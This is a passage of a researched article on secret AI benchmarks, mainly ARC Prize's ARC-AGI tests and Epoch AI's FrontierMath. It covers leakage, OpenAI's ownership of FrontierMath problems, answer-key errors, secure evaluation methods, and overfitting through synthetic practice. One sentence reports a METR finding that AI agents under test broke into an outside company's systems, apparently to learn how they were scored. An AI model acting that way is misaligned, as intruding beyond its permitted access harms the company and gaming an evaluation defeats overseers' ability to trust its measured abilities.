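Each run adds some risk of a leak. If every run had a 1% chance of leaving a copy somewhere, the chance of at least one copy after 50 runs would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Even if the copy never reached the training data, an engineer who had read the hidden puzzles could write similar ones for practice. The test would then no longer meet Chollet's requirement that the problems be new to the developer.

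Researchers who tested models without such agreements took a much larger risk. In a 2024 survey cited by Rajore and colleagues, Simone Balloccu and colleagues reported that 42% of the papers they reviewed may have leaked data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They counted about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks that went to OpenAI on terms that let it use them to improve its models, though nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

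ARC Prize checks for leakage by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train models on the public tasks, so models should usually score higher on those. If the semi-private scores rise to match the public ones, the hidden tasks may have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when a model gets close to 100% on both sets, so the comparison is least informative for the best models.

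ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores when it verifies programs by outside researchers. It accepts a result if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on the first generation of ARC-AGI, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The comparison can expose a program that its author has tuned to the public tasks, but a program that had memorised both sets would pass. The 3-point limit also seems too strict. On 120 tasks, a program with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its semi-private score would be within 3 points of that accuracy only about half the time.

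Organisers now have to consider what the AI being tested might do, as well as what its owner might do. In July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how they were scored, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### FrontierMath and its owner

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives sponsors no access to its hidden tasks. A sponsor of FrontierMath, a secret mathematics test by Epoch AI, owned the problems.

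Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written several hundred original problems for it, each with an answer that a program can check. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which Epoch AI had not mentioned publicly before.

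In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the lack of transparency had been a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and said the company had verbally agreed not to train on them.

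Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI was also finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

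The two accounts differ slightly on what Epoch AI was free to disclose. According to Besiroglu, the contract prevented it from disclosing who funded the test. According to the later statement, Epoch AI could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It did tell some of them, but not systematically, and it did not name OpenAI.

When OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could check it on problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

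The promise not to train on the problems didn't remove the conflict of interest. As commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out, OpenAI could still score many versions of a model on FrontierMath during development and keep whatever changes helped, which its competitors couldn't do. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would be reassuring, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it. Besiroglu argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. Such tests do help their internal research, but a company also benefits from a high score when it announces a product.

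Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published when OpenAI released the model, compares its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI could access with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI could not. This allows a rough check on whether access affected the results. By then, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 48 private research-level problems in Tier 4.

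| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions that OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions that OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the other problems | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had helped the model, its scores should have been higher on problems for which the company had the solutions. They were higher in Tiers 1–3, but in Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the samples are too small to rule out much. In Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the advantage runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. Withholding only the solutions is a weaker safeguard than withholding the whole problem, because a company that has the questions can pay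 mathematicians to solve them.

### Errors that outsiders could not find

Some FrontierMath problems also contained errors, which were unrelated to OpenAI's access. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and uses 10% as a cautious estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one of them had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

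In May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid. On 12 June, after people had checked the problems, it released a second version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. This left 338 problems, 12 of them public.

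Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Correcting them raised all the scores but left the ranking of the models similar. The errors therefore badly misled people who used the test to judge how much mathematics AI could do, but not those who used it to compare models. When Epoch AI made its cautious estimate of 10%, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and it concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably out of reach. But 42% of the problems had errors, and if most of these were impossible to answer "correctly", models may have left hardly any sound problems unsolved. Some faulty problems probably did accept a sensible answer, so the number of sound problems left unsolved is unknown, but much of what looked like a limit of AI came from errors in the answer key.

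FrontierMath's errors took about 19 months to come out, and did so because Epoch AI decided to look for them and publish what it found. Secrecy contributed to the delay by keeping outsiders from helping, though research-level problems are hard to check even for the few people who have them. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam became public in January 2025, and FutureHouse had audited part of the exam by July.

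The conflict of interest and the errors require different remedies. An organiser with no sponsor could still have a faulty answer key, and if OpenAI had tuned its models to the problems, it would have gained an advantage even if they contained no errors. Each could also make the other worse, because a developer with access to a faulty answer key can learn to give the expected wrong answers, while a competitor loses marks for solving the same problems correctly.

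### Tier 4 saturates

In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 solved 2% of the Tier 4 problems, though technical faults affected eight of the 48. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had scored 98%, or all but one problem. The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that within days the same model had solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

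OpenAI's access can explain little of this rise, because Anthropic had no access and had already reached 88%. It matters more for the last ten points, which amount to about four problems. Secrecy made it unlikely that models were reciting published solutions, but it could not keep the problems difficult. It also cannot guarantee that a hidden problem is entirely new. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

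### Small sets, few details and trust in the organiser

Secret tests tend to be small, since the organiser cannot invite the public to write or check tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC-AGI-3 has fewer in each hidden set. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 percentage points on either side. Averaging several runs would reduce the error caused by a model's inconsistency, but ARC Prize uses a single run and spends at most $10,000 on it, or about $83 per task for a set of 120.

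Organisers also publish less about hidden tasks. ARC Prize releases models' outputs and task-by-task scores from its public testing, and for ARC-AGI-3 it gives results for individual environments only if they are public. Outsiders therefore can't see what kinds of hidden task a model fails. They also can't compare two models task by task, as Miller recommends for small tests, because they have only the totals. An organiser could solve the second problem by publishing each model's passes and failures under arbitrary task numbers, which would reveal almost nothing about the tasks.

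Researchers outside the major companies have limited access to secret tests. ARC Prize gives its private set only to a few trusted parties. An independent researcher can ask ARC Prize to verify a program, but the program must be open source and run within 12 hours, and ARC Prize reimburses at most $2,500 of the cost. Independent researchers have no regular way to study the hidden tasks themselves, for instance to check whether they differ from the public ones.

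Protecting the tasks can make measurements less precise. Epoch AI did not want to send FrontierMath to the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it ran DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, through another company, Fireworks. The service failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3.

The public has to trust the organiser, which chooses the models, runs the test and marks the answers. Money from AI companies makes that trust harder. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch AI says it kept full editorial independence. ARC Prize discloses its donors and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company's models. It also promises to publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, whatever the sponsor wants. These rules are stricter than FrontierMath's original arrangement, but outsiders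 can't verify from the published scores that ARC Prize follows them.

### Secure hardware and encryption

Rajore and colleagues propose two ways to test a model without showing the tasks to the model's provider or the model to the test's organiser. One uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into. The provider encrypts the model, the organiser encrypts the tasks, and only the protected environment can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases the score. The two sides don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the maker of the hardware.

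The other is secure multi-party computation, which needs no special hardware. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking parts and gives the other side one part of each. The number 7, for example, might become 52 and −45, and neither part alone reveals anything about it. The two sides can add numbers by each working on its own parts, but to multiply them they must exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications.

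The researchers timed the methods with Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on a test of 5,153 text passages. An ordinary run by a third party took 0.0530 seconds per passage. Secure hardware took 0.0535 seconds, about 1% more. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as the ordinary run, and would have required the two sides to exchange about 199 terabytes of data over the whole test.

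Rajore and colleagues call even the slower method tractable, which may be true for the texts of about 100 tokens they used, but OpenAI's o3 preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample on ARC. If the time grew only in proportion to the tokens, one sample would take almost two hours, even on a model far smaller than today's leading ones. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret, and the efficient version assumes that both follow the protocol honestly.

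Secure hardware is much more practical, and the large cloud companies already sell access to it. But the experiment used a single graphics processor, and the leading models need many. For now, ARC Prize's policy relies on contracts with providers, while Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI and, for models such as DeepSeek's, chooses a host it trusts.

### Audits, commitments and retired tasks

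Neither technique checks whether the answer key is right, so Rajore and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample. An auditor picks task numbers at random and checks the tasks, which the organiser hands over. If only 95% of the tasks were sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones would all pass is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The drawback is that the auditor sees those 100 tasks.

Far fewer problems would have been enough for FrontierMath. With errors in 42% of its problems, a random sample of ten would have had a 99.6% chance of including at least one faulty problem. An auditor who recognised only half of the errors would still have had about a 91% chance of finding one. Such an audit would have used up ten problems and some mathematicians' time, and would probably have shown long before 2026 that the 2% figure was far too low.

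The organiser might cheat by giving the auditor better tasks than it uses in the test. A cryptographic commitment can prevent this. Before the audit, the organiser uses a mathematical procedure called a hash function to compute a fingerprint of each task from its text and a random string, then publishes the fingerprints. A fingerprint does not reveal the task, but changing a single character would change the fingerprint. When the auditor asks for task 37, the organiser hands over the text and the random string, and the auditor checks that they produce the published fingerprint. Without the random string, anyone could guess a short answer and check the guess against the fingerprint.

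Commitments would also show whether an organiser had secretly replaced tasks between two models' tests. To prove that a particular score came from the committed tasks without revealing them, the organiser would need secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing the data behind it. A commitment doesn't improve the tasks themselves, which may still have wrong answers.

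Organisers have adopted weaker versions of these checks. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods, data security and publication standards, but not individual results. Epoch AI itself carried out the 2026 review of FrontierMath. It gives its test sets dated version names and describes changes in a public log, which is useful, but outsiders must trust its account of what each version contained. ARC Prize's policy does not provide for fingerprints of the hidden tasks.

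Publishing old tasks would allow the most thorough check, because anyone could then look for errors and see what the scores had measured. The 12 public FrontierMath problems already allow this on a small scale. Epoch AI found an error in the statement of one of them, and several models had solved the problem correctly as written. But 12 problems are too few to represent the rest, and an organiser may choose its best problems as examples.

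The usual objection to publishing a test's tasks is that they become training material, so researchers lose a fair way to compare new models with old ones. This matters less once a test has saturated, because its scores no longer separate the best models. Tier 4 has reached that point, but publication is not Epoch AI's decision alone. Under the terms it disclosed in 2025, Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share any of the 300 problems originally commissioned, and OpenAI also paid for the later, harder ones.

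## ARC-AGI-2 and training on look-alike tasks, 2025–2026

Developers can prepare for a secret test without seeing it if its makers have published enough tasks of the same kind. ARC Prize came to believe this had happened with ARC-AGI-2, the second generation of its grid puzzles, released on 24 March 2025. The best verified score on the hidden tasks rose from 3% to over 92% in about 14 months.

### What ARC Prize changed

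In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) list several faults in the first version of the benchmark. Programs that only searched through combinations of operations had solved about half of the private tasks. Four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and given participants an estimated 10,000 scores on them, so teams could gradually adapt to those tasks. The public evaluation tasks were also easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

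ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. According to ARC Prize's launch announcement (2025), the organisers removed every evaluation task that a team had solved in the 2020 competition. They also matched the three sets for difficulty, so that people's average accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between sets. Reviewers treated two tasks as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both.

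Reasoning models of the time could usually find one rule that applied to a whole grid, so the designers wrote tasks with several rules that affect one another. Four public tasks show what they had in mind:

- In 898e7135, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, changes the size of the coloured objects and fits each into the hole with its shape.
- In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on the one before.
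- In b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks shapes at the left or right edge, depending on the colour of their outlines.
- In e3721c99, rectangles with holes act as a key. A shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes.

The program that won in 2020 scored 17.0% on the semi-private tasks of the first generation and 1.6% on those of the second. Some of this drop occurred because the organisers had removed every task the program solved in 2020. They had also studied the weaknesses of early reasoning models before writing new tasks. A test built around current models' failures is likely to show low scores at first and some quick gains later.

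Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their program, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 in 30 seconds of processor time each. The score is self-reported, and the developers could study the tasks and gave the program hand-written pattern detectors. The result still suggests that search with little computing power can solve more of ARC-AGI-2 than the 2020 winner's result implies.

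### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance, which supports the claim that the tasks need no special knowledge. But most sessions took place at one venue in San Diego, so the sample is weak evidence about people elsewhere.

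The organisers kept a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. A third of the tasks had more than one test input, and for these, solving one input was enough to pass the first screening. ARC Prize gives the human panel a score of 100% because the organisers discarded any task that would have lowered it.

The average tester scored 60%, according to the launch announcement. Chollet and colleagues, whose data include sessions up to May 2025, report that people solved 66% of the test inputs they tried, or 75% averaged by task. Three months before the launch, ARC Prize had expected a smart person to score 95%.

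Tasks that most people fail can still meet the two-person requirement. Between two and ten people tried each task, and about nine or ten on average, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. If each of nine people has a 25% chance of solving a task, the probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.75⁹ − 9 × 0.25 × 0.75⁸ ≈ 70%.

A model that scores 80% is well ahead of the average tester's 60%, even though it fails tasks that at least two people solved. That average is a better comparison for a single system working alone than the 100% human score, which means that people can solve every task.

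### Scores by set and budget

ARC Prize distinguishes verified scores, which come from its own runs on hidden tasks, from self-reported ones, which usually come from developers' runs on public tasks. The scores below all come from hidden tasks, either on ARC Prize's leaderboard or in its competition.

| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium effort | Semi-private | 3.0% | — |
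| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 92.5% | — |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | — |

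Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise, so o3's result hardly differs from zero. The two scores from December 2025 appear in ARC Prize's review of the year (2025), and Vahdati and colleagues give the score and cost for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The last two scores come from ARC Prize's results table.

NVARC worked under much tighter limits than the commercial models. Its program had to solve 240 tasks in 12 hours on four graphics processors without internet access. Each submission used about $50 of computing, or 21 cents per task. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost almost 70 times as much per task and could not have entered, because it runs only on Google's computers. The difference between NVARC's 24% and Deep Think's 84.6% therefore reflects their budgets as well as the systems themselves.

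The 2025 competition had 1,455 teams, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. No team came near the grand prize, which required 85% on the private tasks at about $2.50 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says the 2026 Kaggle contest is the last official one to use these tasks. Case and Danger report that a combination of their program and NVARC's scored 31.53% on that contest's running leaderboard. The leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, so this score can't be compared directly with NVARC's 24.03%. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026.

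ARC-AGI-2 no longer clearly separates the best commercial models. On 120 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score is equivalent to 111 correct answers and GPT-6.2's to 115. The 95% Wilson intervals are 86–96% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91–98% for GPT-6.2, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

### Practising for a secret test

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could raise its score without seeing any hidden task:

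1. A model studies the public tasks and writes new ones in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers. Grid puzzles make this easy, because an answer is either exactly right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
5. The improved model writes and solves more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Millions of practice tasks may cover the possible puzzles so densely that nearly every hidden task resembles one the model has already solved. The paper calls this a dense sampling of the task space. The model then has little to work out during the test, even if it has memorised none of the hidden tasks.

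Complex tasks are harder to cover with training puzzles, but generating more puzzles may change that, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every puzzle combines steps from a list of 200. There are 40,000 ordered combinations of two steps, so a million random two-step puzzles would cover each combination about 25 times on average. There are eight million ordered combinations of three steps, so a million random three-step puzzles would cover only about 12% of them, while ten million would cover about 71%. Real tasks also differ in ways that no such list captures, but a model may not need an exact match if it has practised most of the steps together.

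Matching the public and hidden sets solved a problem with the first generation, where a difference between public and hidden scores could simply reflect a difference in difficulty. But it may also have made this kind of practice more effective, because training on imitations of the public tasks also prepares a system for the similar hidden ones. Such practice should raise both scores by about the same amount, so ARC Prize's usual check for overfitting, which compares the two, would not detect it. However, the designers put newly written tasks mainly in the hidden sets, which gives some protection.

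The cost per task doesn't reveal such practice either. ARC Prize introduced this figure because, by Chollet's definition, a system that finds answers by trying millions of possibilities is less intelligent than one that finds them quickly. The figure includes the cost of search during the test but not the cost of training. A developer that spends heavily on training with millions of practice puzzles could even look more efficient, because its model needs less computing for each test task.

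The cost comparison with people is also uncertain. ARC Prize puts the cost of using people at $17 per task, based on what it paid its testers, but thinks $2 to $5 would be possible. Gemini 3 Deep Think was cheaper than people if they cost $17 per task, but at least 2.7 times as expensive if they cost $2 to $5.

### The colour code

The main evidence that developers' models had absorbed ARC material comes from ARC Prize's test of Gemini 3. ARC Prize sends each grid as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours in its instructions. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours that ARC's displays use for 3 and 6.

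Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code and recognised the format. A model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get these two colours right about once in 90 attempts. The code is also not a common convention that a model might apply to any grid of digits. In the standard colour codes for computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

But a model could learn which colour each digit stands for in several ways. ARC's task files contain only digits, so a model trained on those files alone would not know that 3 is green. The colour names appear in papers, blog posts and programs for displaying the puzzles, all of which could be in ordinary web data. They might also appear in reasoning that another model wrote about practice puzzles. The quotation therefore does not show whether Google generated millions of puzzles or merely trained on a large copy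 of the web.

It is also not evidence of cheating, since ARC Prize publishes the training tasks for developers to use. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional. *ARC Prize 2025* says of the overfitting, "we cannot precisely quantify the magnitude of this effect."

Measuring the effect of practice would require changing a model's familiarity with ARC and leaving everything else the same. Beger and colleagues came closest when they replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, though these may also be harder to read. The drop in GPT-5.2's score could even understate the effect, because a model may recognise a familiar type of puzzle in any notation. A developer could test this more directly by training two versions of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores on the hidden tasks. No company is known to have published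 such a comparison for a leading model.

### Refinement loops

Better reasoning during the test could also explain part of the rise. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback, the central theme of that year's progress. In a similar method that Ryan Greenblatt used in 2024, GPT-4o revised programs that failed on the demonstrations. Some later loops have the model write its rules in plain English instead of Python, and with newer models the approach also works on harder puzzles. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's verified score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. More training on ARC-like tasks cannot explain this gain, because the model's weights stayed the same. A difference of 23 points on 120 tasks is also too large to be due to chance.

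The gain raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The loops ARC Prize had seen were also built for particular kinds of task. They depend on the demonstrations, which let a system reject a wrong rule before answering, and many practical problems have no such check. ARC Prize adds that the underlying model still needs enough knowledge of the type of task, so a loop can build on earlier practice as well as replace it.

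Reasoning models can carry out a similar process within their own chains of thought. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, found that a proposed solution broke one of a puzzle's requirements, then examined alternatives. Such corrections suggest that the model was working out the answer, which would be unexpected if practice had made it obvious. Similarly, Gemini 3 Deep Think should not have needed almost $14 of computing per task if dense practice had removed the need for reasoning.

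But a model's heavy use of computation is weak evidence that it needs that much. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro found the answer with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A model set to think for a long time may do so even when the task is easy for it. Limiting the reasoning and measuring how far the ARC-AGI-2 score falls would be more informative, because a model that relies mainly on practice on similar tasks should lose relatively little.

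### Tiny models trained only on ARC

Several researchers have built very small networks trained only on ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the 2025 competition's first prize for papers. It has 7 million parameters, compared with 4 billion in the model that NVIDIA's researchers adapted for NVARC. The network starts with an initial answer and an internal state. It updates the state several times, uses it to improve the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

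CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and trains it for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It aims to find the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that a rule that explains all the demonstrations allows a shorter description than a list of their cells.

The scores below are the developers' own, mostly from public tasks, so they are not comparable with the verified scores above.

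| System | Parameters | First generation | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Mithil Vakde's transformer | — | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that training the model and generating its answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that so little data is enough because every concept in the evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks. His network also trains on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, but not on their answers.

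These results support ARC Prize's concern about the first generation. A network that can only do grid puzzles solved about three-quarters of the public evaluation tasks, so a high score does not prove general ability. If a network can learn that much from about a thousand public puzzles and altered copies of them, a larger model could presumably learn more from millions of generated puzzles.

The small models also count as a success by Chollet's definition, though. His formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, which the ordinary ARC score does not take into account. CompressARC has no experience beyond the puzzle it is solving, so its 20% score may be more impressive than a much higher score from a model trained on the whole web. CompressARC's developers did supply some knowledge through the design of the network, and Cognizant's model has the two-dimensional layout of a grid built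 in.

The small models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 are roughly a quarter to a sixth of their scores on ARC-AGI-1. The new tasks are evidently harder to learn from a limited stock of public examples. NVARC scored higher than any of these models with the help of a great deal of synthetic data. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples, and conclude that reasoning remains "knowledge-bound". Generated puzzles were therefore part of a winning method, but it is unclear from this how much they added or whether another method could have won without them.

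### Two readings of the rise

The drop in score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 has varied widely between models, and by July 2026 it had nearly disappeared for the best ones. o3 at medium effort scored 53.0% on the first generation and 3.0% on the second, a drop by a factor of almost 18. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 68.8%, a factor of less than 1.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% and 92.5%. These results conflict with the view of Vahdati and colleagues, who also argue that every type of system's score falls by a similar factor, of two to three, and that this points to a fundamental limit on combining rules.

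Models with the same score on ARC-AGI-1 can also differ widely on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's results for August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B both scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Grok scored 67.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and Qwen 42.4%. The preview of o3 also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and ARC Prize estimated that it would score at most 15–20% on ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task.

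Newer models may be better at combining rules, or they may have had more practice with puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released three months after OpenAI presented the preview. Under either explanation, a newer model should score higher on ARC-AGI-2 than an older model with the same score on ARC-AGI-1. Better reasoning should also carry over to puzzles in another format, while practice with coloured grids should help much less there. ARC Prize concluded that future hidden tasks would have to differ in kind from the public ones.

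## How ARC-AGI-3 was built and scored, 2025–2026

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The solver has to gather this information itself, whereas a grid puzzle shows all its examples from the start.

The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, takes one action and sees the result, sometimes as a short animation. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. A game can use up to seven actions: four directions, one general-purpose key, a click on a cell, and undo. The player knows which of these are available but not what they do. In games with clicking, ARC Prize doesn't reveal which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

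One of the public games, code-named ls20, uses only the four directions as controls. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version. In the first level, the player has to find out how to move around a map, how to use an object that changes a symbol's shape, and that the exit opens only when the symbol has the right shape. A bar shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. The second level adds objects that refill the bar, in the third the symbol's colour matters too, and in the last the player can see only part of the map. The only feedback is whether a level ends.

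### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize tried out the format in July 2025 with three public games, three hidden ones and a 30-day competition. Most people who played the public games managed to finish them. The competition drew 12 entries, and ARC Prize tested eight on the hidden games. These are some of the results from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025):

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
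|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the screens it has seen and learns from progress | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps screens without learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

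The top two agents mostly explored until they found a winning combination. The third-placed agent, by Rudakov and colleagues, divides the screen into single-coloured shapes, tries the most conspicuous ones first, and records where each action leads. It then heads for the nearest action it has not yet tried. After the team fixed a bug, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games when given eight hours. Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed five hidden levels, while an agent that chose its actions at random completed six in a similar number of actions.

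ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some of the games too easily. It added an undo button and made the available actions clearer. It also planned to limit the length of a run, because some recordings of brute-force play had grown to tens of gigabytes.

The scores in the table already compared agents' action counts with human results, although the ranking was based on levels completed. Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than an agent that completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions.

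### Designing the games

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. The designers first used the Unity game engine but found it too slow, so they replaced it with their own, which can run 1,000 frames per second. Colleagues reviewed each idea before a designer built a prototype, and games that worked when the team tried them went on to outside testers.

The games may assume only core knowledge priors, including basic physics. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels and combines several mechanics. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to use together what earlier ones introduced. These rules can't exclude everything people know from other games. In ls20, players who have seen keys, exits, energy bars and limited lives before have an advantage, as does a language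 model trained on descriptions of such games.

The studio checked for duplicate games by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them. For example, if the separate solutions to two games have 200 and 300 lines, a single program of 250 lines or fewer that solves both suggests that the games are too similar. A longer program doesn't prove that they are different, since there may be a shorter one that nobody has found.

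Automated tests checked whether games could be won by luck. No level after the tutorial was allowed to be beaten in runs of up to a million random actions. A second program mapped the situations a player could reach and estimated how often random play would win. The studio's limit was one win in 10,000 attempts. Random play wins the first level of ls20 with a probability of exactly 1 in 355, which is above the limit, but the designers accept occasional lucky wins in tutorials.

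The preview, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, shows why the limit matters. If each attempt lasts 100 actions, a random player can make up to 960 attempts. With all 960, it would have a 93% chance of winning a level if its chance per attempt is 1 in 355, but only a 9% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. The limit gives less protection against a systematic search like that of Rudakov and colleagues, because such a search doesn't keep repeating useless actions.

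### Public and hidden games

The finished benchmark has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had far more public tasks than hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper on the benchmark, describes the public games as a demonstration rather than a training set. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones, so studying the public games should help developers less than it did with the earlier grid puzzles.

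The hidden games still share their screen format, actions and level structure with the public ones. ARC Prize also publishes its engine and a guide to building games with it, so a developer could generate similar games for training, much as developers could with the earlier puzzles.

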